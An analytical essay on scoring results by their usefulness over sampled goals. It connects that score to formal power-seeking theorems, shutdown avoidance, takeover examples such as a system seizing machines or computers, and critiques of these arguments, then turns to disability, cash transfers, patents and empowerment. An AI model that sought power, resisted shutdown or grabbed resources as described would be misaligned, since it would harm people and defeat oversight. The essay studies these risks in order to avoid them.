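*Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (Wernhard, 2026) describes a program that generates proofs and chooses lemmas without trying to reach any particular theorem. It starts from three axioms of propositional logic, the logic of statements joined by words such as "if" and "not". One of its methods treats a formula as a valuable lemma if the formula's proof shortens many of the proofs the program has already generated.

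Wernhard tested the results on 1,374 theorems from Metamath, a human-curated database of formal proofs. The program had generated proofs of 734 of them. With the program's lemmas, Vampire could prove 94% of the theorems, up from 74%, and leanCoP could prove 44%, up from 7%. Some of this gain may have come from lemmas that were themselves among the test theorems. Even so, the program found many theorems that people had considered worth recording, though in a field where people had already chosen the axioms.

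## Why the highest scores go to power and general resources

When every sampled goal is to prove a theorem, a good lemma gets a high usefulness score. When the goals can refer to anything in the world, the highest scores go to things that help with almost any goal, such as money, energy, computing time and control over other people. This happens even if the designer never intended it, because the score measures the same quantity that alignment researchers use to define power.

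### The score as added power

Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E over R ~ D of [ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function sampled from the goal distribution D, and V*_R(s) is the total reward a perfect solver can collect starting from s. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and is closer to 1 for a more patient solver. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting point, and the factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

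Suppose that a household is in situation s₀ without a battery and in s₁ with one. Substituting the definition into the usefulness score gives

U(battery) = γ/(1 − γ) × [POWER(s₁) − POWER(s₀)] + average of [R(s₁) − R(s₀)]

The last term is zero if every situation has the same average reward. The score then equals the power that the battery adds times a constant, so ranking results by usefulness is the same as ranking them by added power. This also holds for an imperfect solver if the designer uses Turner and colleagues' definition of power for weaker solvers.

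Turner and colleagues prove that power is at its maximum in a situation from which the solver can move to any situation in a single step and stay there. A machine that gave its owner any world the owner asked for would therefore get the highest possible score.

For a patient solver, high scores also require lasting changes. If the solver can always get from either of two situations to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the powers of the two situations differ by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A tool that the solver can pick up or put down in one step at any time therefore adds almost no power. Permanently gaining access to something that was out of reach, or permanently removing a threat to the solver, can add a lot.

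How strongly the score favours extreme power depends on the goals. Suppose that there are 1,000 possible final outcomes and the solver can currently reach ten. It can take a gamble that will either give it access to all 1,000 or leave it with only one:

| Sampled goals | Value with 1 outcome | With 10 | With 1,000 | Highest acceptable risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent value from 0 to 1 for every outcome | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.999 | 18% |
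| One outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 99% |

A system that maximises the average should gamble whenever the risk of failure is below the figure in the last column. In the first row, the solver's ten outcomes usually include a good one, so a failed gamble would lose it a lot. In the second row, the solver would fail at almost every goal without gambling, so it should accept a 99% risk of losing nearly all its choices.

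### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The formula shows what the score rewards. Turner and colleagues' main theorem is about whether a solver with a single unknown goal will usually seek power to achieve it.

For example, suppose a robot can end up in a workshop, in a garden, or permanently shut down, and its goal assigns these outcomes the values 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six possible orders, and the workshop or the garden is best in the other four. If there were 99 places instead of two, and all the values were different, shutdown would be best in only one of every hundred orders.

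The theorem generalises this to outcomes in which the solver keeps moving. Each long-run pattern of behaviour records the share of time the solver spends in each situation. Let D₁ and D₂ be two groups of patterns available from the same starting point, and let φ be a relabelling that swaps some pairs of situations and leaves the others alone. Then

if φ(D₂) ⊆ D₁, then P(D₁ contains a best pattern) ≥most P(D₂ contains a best pattern)

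In words, D₁ contains a copy of D₂, possibly with other patterns besides. The symbol ≥most means that, for any distribution of reward functions, at least as many of its relabelled versions favour D₁ as favour D₂. The theorem has three further conditions:

- The world has a finite number of situations and actions, and the solver always knows which situation it is in.
- The solver perfectly maximises its average reward over the long run.
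- No pattern outside the two groups that could be uniquely best shares a situation with a pattern inside them.

Shutdown is a single pattern that the solver can never leave, so by staying on it can usually reach a copy of that pattern and many others. Turner and colleagues conclude that perfect solvers tend to avoid shutdown in many such worlds. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own scoring.

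The theorem covers only where solvers end up, and irregular chance events can make its copying condition hard to meet. Turner and colleagues write that the theorem does not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. Trained programs are rarely optimal, and most real tasks involve hidden information. Designers also choose rewards deliberately, so some relabelled versions of a reward function are much more likely than others. The claim that patient solvers tend to gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture.

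*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the analysis of power to solvers that are slightly worse than optimal. Suppose a solver always gets within ε of the best possible value per step. If one situation gives a perfect solver more than ε more power than another situation does, it also gives the imperfect solver more power. The result allows for small mistakes, but it doesn't show which goals a system will acquire in training.

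Even a perfect solver does not always do best by seeking power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north lets the solver reach three final outcomes, while going north-east lets it reach only two of them. With independent values between 0 and 1, power is 0.75 to the north and 0.67 to the north-east. But for two-thirds of goals, the best outcome is one of the two to the north-east, so going north is a detour.

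The northern situation would still have the higher usefulness score. Counting the goals for which an action is better ignores how much each goal gains or loses, whereas an average includes those amounts. A patient solver loses very little by taking a detour, but it can lose a lot if it can no longer reach the best outcome. The score can therefore be higher for the option with more power even when that option is not better for most of the sampled goals.

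### Having power and seeking it

Many arguments about dangerous AI start from the claim that power would help with most goals and conclude that most agents will seek it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* treats these as separate claims. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might fail. Gallow finds it plausible that some of the things usually proposed as useful means would be valuable to have, and mainly disputes that agents will pursue them.

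The usefulness score favours power if having power helps with most goals, because the score ignores the time and resources needed to obtain a result unless the designer subtracts them. A system that maximises the score therefore seeks power for its solver, whether or not agents with random goals would seek it themselves.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. The values it assigns to possible worlds are independent of each other, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same average. In a single choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more options, and values that follow a bell curve, it is slightly more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. In one example, it chooses among three options with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

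This bias arises because a guaranteed outcome may be very good or very bad, while an option with many possible outcomes usually has a value closer to the average. The guaranteed outcome is therefore more likely to be the best of several options, and also more likely to be the worst. The bias gives the agent no general reason to survive or gather resources. For example, if the agent is highly disruptive, protecting its life may leave more to chance than ending it.

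Gallow also finds that agents with random desires are biased towards keeping those desires unchanged and choosing options that allow more choices later. These biases can overlap with a desire for power but are distinct from it. Choosing among more options takes more effort, and having more options than other people can cause resentment. A score leaves out both drawbacks if it is calculated for a perfect solver and without other people's reactions.

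Gallow's results for single choices differ from Turner and colleagues' partly because Gallow lets an agent care about which action it takes as well as the final outcome. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi may object to taking a break to gather resources. Gallow thinks this assumption is more realistic, because real choices always differ in some way that an agent could care about.

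A designer can't easily use this freedom to stop the score from rewarding power. If random goals can reward any sequence of actions, even something as useful as a bridge scores nothing. Limiting the goals to final outcomes fixes this, but then controlling which outcomes are possible also becomes useful.

### Objections about trained systems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the power-seeking theorems don't show that AI will disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Agents that value power may also stop well short of taking over the world.

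This reasoning is stronger for people than for randomly sampled goals, which usually contain no such scruples. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) notes that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. The two attitudes therefore cancel out in an average over symmetric goals. Scruples would affect the score only if the designer chose goals that included them.

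Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem as a forecast. The first is that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering people. In the theorem, power means the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could use it to save whales. Evidence that a system would resist shutdown if it were trying to take over doesn't show that it would try to take over.

Thorstad's second objection is to predicting behaviour by counting states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent can only do things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can make AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland, or sensible agents will see that its states are all much the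 same, in which case counting states was a poor way to predict their behaviour.

The usefulness score doesn't distinguish important outcomes from meaningless ones unless the designer builds that distinction in. With independent random values, a box that can display 99 meaningless patterns gives a solver who can do nothing else an average value of 0.99, while a door to two important places gives that solver only 0.67. The Dreamland example weakens the case that high scores always go to dangerous kinds of power, but also suggests that some of the highest scores may go to things nobody needs.

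The third objection is that relabelling an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that does not mean he could easily have become a robber. Similarly, training may make some values far more likely than others.

This is a persuasive criticism of forecasts about trained systems. It doesn't help the usefulness score, because a designer who samples goals from a symmetric distribution does give the robber's goal as much weight as the helper's.

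Thorstad also expects capable systems to learn enough about morality to avoid extreme misunderstandings. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A single conversation is weak evidence about how a system will act with real power. More importantly for the sampled-goal proposal, this safeguard requires the system to understand people, which designers who avoid human models are trying to prevent.

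*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a further criticism: claims about means that serve most goals need an account of what counts as promoting a goal. The usefulness score defines promoting a goal as raising attainable value. This definition makes the score calculable, but it doesn't show that people would accept every such increase as progress.

### How strongly random goals favour power

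Tarsney agrees with the critics that the usual arguments are incomplete, but tries to recover what is true in them. An agent faces a set of possible plans, and each plan gives every outcome a probability. Tarsney assumes that outcomes are interchangeable before we know the agent's goal, that no region of possible values has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. Four ways of having more power then lead to different predictions:

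| What the more powerful position offers | How an agent with random goals will choose |
|---|---|
| All the probabilities the other position offers, and some others | More likely to choose it than not |
| Improvement on the other position in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| A relabelled copy of what the other position offers, and some others | At least as likely to choose it |
| A relabelled copy, with improvement in every direction | More likely to choose it than not |

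General resources come closest to the second row. More money or energy can make success at almost any goal more likely, so almost any agent has a reason to take it if doing so means giving up nothing. Tarsney notes that this is an idealisation, and that real choices usually close off some possibilities. Information fits the first row more loosely. An agent that gets information without giving anything up can always ignore it, so having it never makes any plan unavailable.

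In the third row, more power doesn't necessarily make the agent more likely to choose a position. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes, A, B and C. Going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose either 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers A to B goes up, and one that prefers B to A goes down, so the agent is equally likely to go either way.

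If the three outcomes have independent values between 0 and 1, going down is still worth more on average (0.53) than going up (0.50). Here too, the score rewards extra options more consistently than a random agent would seek them.

Tarsney also proves that his assumptions are not enough to rank every pair of positions by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that likes everything except one disaster prefers the first position, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11.

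The usefulness score can always rank the two positions, but only after the designer chooses a goal distribution. If each outcome's value is drawn independently from 0 to 1, ruling out the worst outcome is worth 0.55 on average and boosting the best one is worth 0.57. Even if the designer wants the score to measure general power, the goal distribution determines which kind of power counts most.

These disagreements matter less as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with that ability can prevent disasters and secure rare successes. Almost any agent would therefore want it, unless the drawbacks of seeking it were too great or the agent could already expect a very good outcome. Tarsney expects that we can predict less from random goals in a world where many agents limit each other's power and seeking more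 power carries serious risks.

### A kitchen that stays ready

Keeping options open can also lead a machine to avoid doing damage. Turner and colleagues note that a robot crossing a room will usually avoid breaking a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. Some alignment researchers hope that an AI system could behave well by protecting the means that many different goals share.

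The main example is a cook baking a cake. If the cook cares only about baking that one cake, it doesn't matter whether the oven melts once the cake is done. But if the cook goes out to buy cocoa for the cake, it does matter whether the eggs get smashed on the way. Buying cocoa is only a means to baking the cake, so the cook has to avoid damaging other things the cake needs.

A restaurant cook who doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow has reason to protect tools and ingredients that could be used in many dishes. Since other cooks share the kitchen, it also helps to leave the eggs where they will look for them and to work predictably. Clean plates and clear counters are useful for almost every dish. Someone who cared only about one cake might take them all, but a cook who wants the restaurant to succeed will leave them free for the others.

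The researchers suggest building an AI system whose goals are all of this second kind. It would have no final aim of its own and would try not to interfere with the means people need for their various plans. The researchers hope such a system would be corrigible, meaning it would let people correct it or switch it off.

The strongest reply is that the cooks cooperate because they all want the same restaurant to succeed. An agent that pursued only resources useful for many goals might fill the world with batteries, computers and robots, and then guard them from people who wanted to use them, because knowing that something is useful to everyone doesn't give the agent a reason to share it.

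The hopeful side answered that the system would build these things only where they didn't interfere with other plans, and would leave them available for people to use. The critic then found the idea more promising but still doubted that fixed limits would work. If the limits allow ordinary work, a capable system may find ways around them, and if they are strict enough to prevent that, the system may be unable to do anything. A system with a human supervisor can ask for help in unclear cases, but this proposal doesn't necessarily include one.

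A middle position is that shared means could let designers specify a system's goals much less precisely. Designers might not need a complete description of what everyone wants, but they would still have to decide whose plans count. Rules that keep a kitchen ready for any dish do little to keep it habitable for cockroaches, and campers who play loud music far from other people may disturb every animal in the wood. This seems the most defensible version of the argument, since the cooks' good behaviour depends on caring about a particular group.

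### Means that never reach an end

The objection about batteries is especially serious for a system that maximises its usefulness score at every moment. Attainable value is what a solver could achieve, whether or not it does. Heating a house burns fuel that could have helped with many later goals. If the house's present temperature doesn't affect the average reward, the system has a reason to save the fuel and leave the house cold.

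*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how a small reward for a means can have this effect. Its example has an ordinary state with reward 0, a means with a true reward of −1, and an end with a large reward. The agent has to pass through the means to reach the end, and then spends a long time in the ordinary state before it can try again.

Suppose the end is worth 100 and the agent can reach it about once every hundred steps, so it earns roughly 1 per step. If the designer mistakenly assigns the means a reward of 5, the agent can earn 5 per step by staying there forever. Its true reward while it stays there is −1 per step, the worst possible average in this example. The mistaken reward is small compared with the value of the end, but the agent can collect it at every step.

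Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind produces the worst behaviour in their example if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They expect similar problems in more complex settings where people can reach an end only occasionally but a machine can easily stay at the means. Their theorem does not show how common such settings are.

Using a human model does not automatically solve this. Someone may choose vegetables for the taste or for their health, and the choice alone does not show which. Marklund and colleagues show that a standard way of learning rewards from choices can count a situation's expected future benefits as immediate enjoyment. In their simplest case, where people compare single steps and take the future into account, the learned reward for a means exactly matches how much it helps with later ends.

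Sampling goals avoids this error of interpretation, but it doesn't determine when to stop gathering power and resources and start using them. A designer could avoid that problem by scoring a result once and letting people decide how to use it. This is much safer than giving a machine the permanent task of raising the score.

### Who controls the resources

The kitchen example is reassuring because other cooks can use the clean plates. If the solver is the AI system, plates it controls raise the score even if nobody else can use them. The preservation penalty therefore counts gains in the system's abilities as well as losses.

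Suppose a workshop has ten machines, and each can produce one outcome with an independent value between 0 and 1. The AI system controls two machines and a person controls eight. If the system takes seven of the person's machines, its average attainable value rises from 0.67 to 0.90, while the person's falls from 0.89 to 0.50. The takeover therefore scores 0.23 if the system is the solver and −0.39 if the person is.

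Power doesn't always move from one agent to another in this way. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all want the same toppings, but each would go along with any other suggestion, so each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when people want different things and will not defer to each other. An AI system could give people more options without taking any away, but a score calculated for the system alone would not reward this.

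### Restricting the score to mathematics

Turner and colleagues point out that if every sampled goal rewards being shut down, even the shutdown state has maximal power. Power therefore depends on which goals are sampled, and designers can use this by sampling only goals from a formal domain, such as proving theorems. The score then measures power to prove theorems, and the highest scores should go to general lemmas and proof methods.

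But restricting the goals is not enough if the solver can act in the physical world. Turner and colleagues mention an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an agent turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. The assigned goal is purely mathematical, but more computers make it easier to achieve.

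The same thing could happen with a score for theorems. Suppose a proving program can prove 60% of sampled theorems. A new lemma raises this to 62%, while ten times as much computing raises it to 70%. If the extra computing counts as a result, it scores 0.10 and the lemma only 0.02. To prevent this, the designer has to fix the amount of computing the program can use and score only mathematical results.

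When the goals, solver and results are all restricted, taking someone's money or disabling an off-switch cannot raise the score. General resources still score well, but they are now things like lemmas that shorten many proofs. Mathematicians usually want such lemmas, although the score may undervalue a result that matters greatly for one problem.

The system that searches for these lemmas needs separate restrictions, because a narrow score doesn't limit what the system may do to find high-scoring results. Its solver may have a fixed budget, but the search could still benefit from more computing. If the system can buy computers or break into them, it has the same reason to do so as Minsky's agent.

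The original problem can also return when someone uses a result outside mathematics. A fast method for factoring large numbers could help with many problems in number theory, but it could also let its owner read messages protected by some common kinds of encryption. A score based on theorems would include only the first benefit. A planning method that works on thousands of abstract puzzles might help an army or a company as much as a mathematician. To judge whether releasing it would be good for people, someone has to consider who would use it and whose power it would increase.

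## Needs that an average over goals leaves out

A result can have a high usefulness score without giving anyone dangerous power, and still do little for the people who need help most. A rare emergency can have little effect on an average over goals, and a score based on a standard solver can leave out the needs of disabled people. If goals are sampled without regard to what people value, the score also gives a designer no reason to prefer medicine to poison, or a song to noise.

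The best defence of the average is that general means, such as money, tools and skills, let people meet needs that no designer foresaw. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described parents who reason this way. They can't know what their children will want in life, so they have them taught skills for many possible purposes. Kant complained that such parents are so anxious about skills that they neglect to teach their children which purposes are worth having.

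A large experiment in Kenya shows how much general means can achieve. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) studied one-time payments of $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households. A charity chose households with thatched roofs, a rough sign of poverty, and attached no conditions to the money. Among households that had a pregnancy while the payments were arriving, infant deaths fell by 48%, or more than 19 per thousand births. Hospital births rose by 45%, and women roughly halved their working hours around the time of a birth. The charity didn't have to know which households were expecting a child or what they would need.

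### A rare goal that matters more than the others

Infant deaths are rare even in poor villages, so the payments met a rare and serious need. They could do so because families were free to spend the money on whatever was most urgent. Most useful things are less flexible than money, so how the designer weights the goals matters more for them.

When the household with ten equally weighted goals compared a battery with a glucose monitor, the battery led narrowly, by 0.08 to 0.07. Now let the health goal have weight w, and let the nine everyday goals share the rest equally. The battery adds 0.1 to eight of those nine, and the monitor adds 0.7 to the health goal, so the scores are

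battery: (1 − w) × 8/9 × 0.1

monitor: w × 0.7

The monitor scores higher than the battery when w is above about 11.3%. If w is 20%, the monitor scores 0.14 and the battery 0.07. If w is 1%, the monitor scores 0.007 and the battery 0.088.

A designer who based the weights on a record of what the household does each day might well give the health goal 1%, since most days bring no medical emergency. But the weight also has to reflect how important a goal is. If the health goal comes up on 1% of occasions, the monitor scores higher only if success on those occasions matters about 13 times as much as success at an everyday project. Most people would put the ratio far higher when someone's life is in danger, but a designer can't get this ratio from random sampling.

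Even with a suitable ratio, a program can get the ranking wrong by drawing too few goals. If the health goal comes up 1% of the time and matters 20 times as much as the others, the exact scores are 0.14 for the monitor and 0.09 for the battery. A program that estimates them from 100 sampled goals has a 37% chance of never drawing the health goal and so giving the monitor a score of zero. The designer can prevent this by including every serious goal in every sample, but has to know which goals are serious.

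Ranking results by the household's least achievable goal protects the health goal without weights, but the rule is too extreme. A device that raised the health goal from 0.20 to 0.21 and did nothing else would beat the battery. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) criticises a similar rule, which always puts the worst-off person first, because it ignores how many people would gain or lose, and by how much.

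A natural compromise is to put the worst-off person ahead of any one better-off person, but not necessarily ahead of several. Sen points to a proof that this rule ends up putting the worst-off person ahead of any number of others, if it has to rank every possible distribution of welfare and can compare two situations only by people's welfare in them. The theorem is about people, but a designer who applied the compromise to goals would face the same difficulty, so somebody probably has to judge how much each goal matters.

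Money partly avoids the problem because a household can use it to buy a monitor, but it still has to arrive in time. In Kenya, payments reduced infant deaths, but not if a household's last payment came before the final three months of pregnancy. The reduction was also concentrated in households with the smallest predicted financial gains, so an evaluator who scored the payments by later income would have overlooked the families they helped most.

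### The same goods in different hands

Better weights don't help if the designer is wrong about what people can do with a result. Sen raises this problem with the philosopher John Rawls's method of comparing how well off people are by their primary goods. These are things that any rational person presumably wants, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect, so they closely resemble general resources. Sen objects that the same goods don't let everyone do the same things. People's needs vary with their health, climate, work and body size, and an income that lets most people get around may not be enough for someone who cannot walk.

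Rawls worried that hard cases distract us by arousing pity for people whose lives are distant from ours. Sen answers that leaving out disabilities for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also thinks it is a kind of fetishism to treat goods as an advantage in themselves, because the advantage lies in the relationship between goods and a person.

Attainable value describes such a relationship, since it depends on both the result and the solver. But if a designer uses one standard solver for everybody, people with the same goods and surroundings get the same score, even if they differ in what they can do.

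For example, a village might choose between a bus with steps that serves two new places and a step-free bus that serves one. If every place has an independent random value between 0 and 1, the average gains are:

| Bus | Resident who can climb steps | Wheelchair user | All residents, if one in ten uses a wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|
| With steps, two places | 0.25 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Step-free, one place | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

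With a standard solver who can climb steps, the bus with steps wins. Accurate information about the residents lowers its score but doesn't change the decision. The bus with steps would keep winning until a third of the residents used wheelchairs, because in an average, a somewhat larger gain for most people can outweigh the complete exclusion of a few.

Better information can even leave a disabled person worse off. Sen imagines someone who, because of a disability, gets half as much benefit as another person from any income. If the two share £100, and benefit rises with the square root of income, a designer who treats both as standard solvers gives them £50 each. A designer who models them correctly and maximises their total benefit gives the disabled person £20 and the other person £80. Sen notes that this doesn't always happen, since extra income sometimes does more good for the disabled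 person.

Asking people how satisfied they are would not solve the problem either. A disabled person who is cheerful by nature, or who has learned to expect little, may be as satisfied as anyone else and still be unable to leave the house. This problem affects models of human users trained on people's ratings as much as it affects sampled goals.

Sen suggests looking instead at basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, get enough nourishment, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. A designer could treat these as a short list of goals that every solver should be able to achieve. Sen accepts that the weight of each capability depends on the society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* mentions that he often cites Adam Smith on how a country's wealth and customs affect what people regard as a necessity. The designer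 therefore needs to know about people in general, but doesn't have to guess what a particular person wants at the moment.

The Kenyan results partly support the defence of general means. Hospital births rose mainly among households closer to a hospital, yet infant deaths also fell substantially in remote areas, where Walker and colleagues found little sign that families used more health care. Better nutrition and more rest probably helped. Money was therefore useful even where a service was hard to reach. But money can't buy a wheelchair user a ride on a step-free bus if nobody runs one.

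### Medicine and poison

General means also help people who want to do harm. Kant remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are equally valuable in one respect, since each achieves its purpose perfectly. They also get equal usefulness scores if every goal is exactly as likely as its reverse. Goals have this symmetry when each outcome is given an independent random value between 0 and 1, because a value of 0.1 is as likely as 0.9.

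Let g be a goal and −g its reverse, which gives every outcome the opposite value. A perfect solver pursuing −g makes the value of g as low as possible. The average attainable value for the two goals is therefore

½ × (V_g + V_−g) = ½ × (highest value of g within reach − lowest value of g within reach)

A result scores well if it widens the range between the best and worst outcomes the solver can bring about, in either direction.

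With symmetric goals, the score measures how much the solver can control a patient's health, not how healthy the patient is. For example, a patient might have a 50% chance of recovery if nobody intervenes. A medicine lets the solver raise this chance to 90%, and a poison lets the solver lower it to 10%. Each widens the range of chances the solver can bring about by 0.4 and scores 0.2. If the solver already has the poison, locking it away scores −0.2. Clean water that raises the patient's chance to 90% whatever the solver does scores zero, because it raises the best and worst outcomes equally.

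Aristotle observes in *Metaphysics* that the same capacity covers both health and illness, and concludes that being healthy is better than merely having the capacity for it. He also thought that an art such as medicine is by nature about health, and only secondarily about illness. A designer who wants randomly sampled goals to favor health in a similar way has to build in that bias.

Sampling goals that people actually have removes most of the symmetry between the medicine and the poison. If 99 people want the patient to recover for every one who wants the opposite, the medicine scores 0.396 and the poison 0.004. The poison still counts as slightly useful, so to exclude it the designer has to decide that the poisoner's goal shouldn't count.

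Rawls makes a judgement of this kind in a passage that Sen quotes, arguing that people who enjoy seeing others with less liberty have no claim to that enjoyment. Sen thinks a weaker judgement is enough to reject the view that only the strength of a satisfaction matters. We could ignore such pleasures, or give them less weight than equally strong pleasures from food or work. Either way, somebody has to make a value judgement, even if more goals are sampled. That judgement is also hard to write down as a rule, since a surgeon and an attacker may both want to make the same cut.

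The defence of general means is weakest against this objection. If people can use a tool for good purposes its designers didn't foresee, they can also use it to cause unforeseen harm. The payments in Kenya saved lives because parents wanted their children to live, and a symmetric set of random goals doesn't reflect that preference.

### Songs and other ends

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a means as something that makes an end possible, and argues that if all worth were conditional, nothing would have absolute worth. Kant reserves absolute worth for persons, but people also want songs for their own sake, and they may want a chair to be beautiful as well as strong. It is hard to score a song or a chair's beauty by how much it helps with further goals.

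A system might choose what to make by averaging the benefit over 1,000 equally likely goals, one of which is to hear a new song. Writing the song takes that goal from unmet (0) to fully met (1) and scores 0.001. A torch that adds 0.1 to each of 20 other goals scores 0.002. If the goals instead assign random values to sounds, the song is no more likely to have a high value than a recording of traffic. Two equally strong chairs, one beautiful and one ugly, get the same score whether the goals ignore appearance or value it at random.

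A designer could choose between the chairs by predicting which one people will enjoy, but this requires a model of human users. It may be worth making an exception and using one here. A reviewer can approve a bus network that fails its passengers, but approval has less room to diverge from what people want in a song, because listeners' enjoyment is a large part of what makes it good. Some risk remains, since a catchy tune can win high ratings and soon become tiresome.

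General means help people obtain things they value for their own sake. The Kenyan women used some of what they gained to rest, which surveys of household spending rarely record. The money's usefulness score would reflect that it made rest possible, but the score would be the same if none of the women had rested. Money can also buy a concert ticket, but somebody still has to write the music, and a system that made only the highest-scoring things might never write any.

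### What patent examiners ask for

Patent examiners also judge whether new things are useful, often before anyone has bought them, but they don't take an average. In *Brenner v. Manson* (1966), the US Supreme Court considered a chemist's process for making a known steroid. The chemist had not shown a use for the steroid, but pointed out that a closely related compound had inhibited tumours in mice. The Court ruled that this was not enough. It required a substantial use, with a specific benefit in a currently available form.

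The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) follows this ruling in its *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* (2013). Examiners look for a specific, substantial and credible use, and reject "throw-away" uses such as landfill. The office's older *Revised Interim Utility Guidelines Training Materials* explain that if such uses counted, any device would be useful as a paperweight, and any molecule containing carbon as fuel. Feeding a genetically modified mouse to a snake doesn't count, because any mouse would do and a modified one might cost tens of thousands of dollars to produce.

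If the baseline is an empty room, an average over goals can give a broken machine credit for every goal that involves holding down paper or propping open a door. A realistic baseline removes much of this credit, because most households already have something heavy.

A specific use can be broad. The USPTO accepts that gas chromatographs have a specific use, although laboratories analyse many compounds with them. It contrasts such tools with five short genetic sequences from maize that a court found unpatentable in 2005. The applicant had listed seven uses, but these applied equally to any of the more than 32,000 sequences in the application. Examiners ask what the particular invention offers that others of its kind do not.

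An invention needs only one credible use to pass the examiner's test, so the glucose monitor could pass for its single purpose even if a household needed it on only 1% of occasions. The battery would pass too, and because the test doesn't rank inventions, it couldn't help the household decide which one to buy.

Patent law doesn't solve the other problems either. Examiners judge whether a use is credible from the standpoint of a person with ordinary skill in the field, which reveals little about who couldn't use the invention. American judges used to say that inventions harmful to society couldn't be patented. The Federal Circuit, the main US court for patent appeals, abandoned that doctrine in a 1999 case, according to *Deceptive Patents* (2017), though it survives in many parts of the world. Under the court's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Protection of Harmful Creations*, an invention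 needs only some identifiable benefit. US courts thus separated usefulness from harmlessness, and the designer of a usefulness score would have to do the same.

Justice Harlan, dissenting in *Brenner v. Manson*, gave a version of the argument for general means. Chemists build on each other's discoveries, so a process with no known use may help someone else develop a useful product. The majority worried that a patent on such a process would let its owner block research across a large and unknown area. A usefulness score grants no monopoly, so its designer has less reason to require a known use and can give some credit to a compound or lemma that may turn out to have one.

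## Measuring what people, and not the machine, become able to do

A bus with steps scores well if the designer assumes a solver who can climb them, and a robot that seizes a workshop's machines scores well if the solver is the robot itself. A designer can correct both scores by calculating attainable value for the people who will live with the result, based on what they can do. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on assistants (programs or robots that act alongside a person) rather than on finished designs such as bus networks.

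### Empowerment

Many of these assistants try to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how strongly someone's actions determine what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005:

empowerment(s) = max I(actions; later situation | s)

Here s is the person's present situation, and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later situation. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions. If chance plays no part, empowerment is log2 of the number of different situations the person can bring about in a fixed number of steps. Somebody facing four doors to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the doors lead to the same room, that falls to 1.58 bits.

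This calculation needs no list of goals. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Polani proposed that three empowerment rules could replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, according to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026). One of the rules was to keep the human's empowerment high.

The same paper shows how empowerment can differ from the ability to achieve goals. Relabelling a person's actions leaves the mutual information unchanged, but can reduce the person's success rate to zero. For example, a lift with eight buttons for eight floors gives a passenger 3 bits of empowerment. If someone moves every label to a different button, the empowerment is still 3 bits, but a passenger who trusts the labels never reaches the right floor.

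### Assistants that clear the way

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared an assistant that increases a person's empowerment with one that infers the person's goal. The title stands for "assistance via empowerment". In a small simulated world, blocks too heavy for the person to move trapped them in a corner or in the centre. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. Each figure comes from 100 trials with random goals, and the steps are averages over successful trials:

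| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
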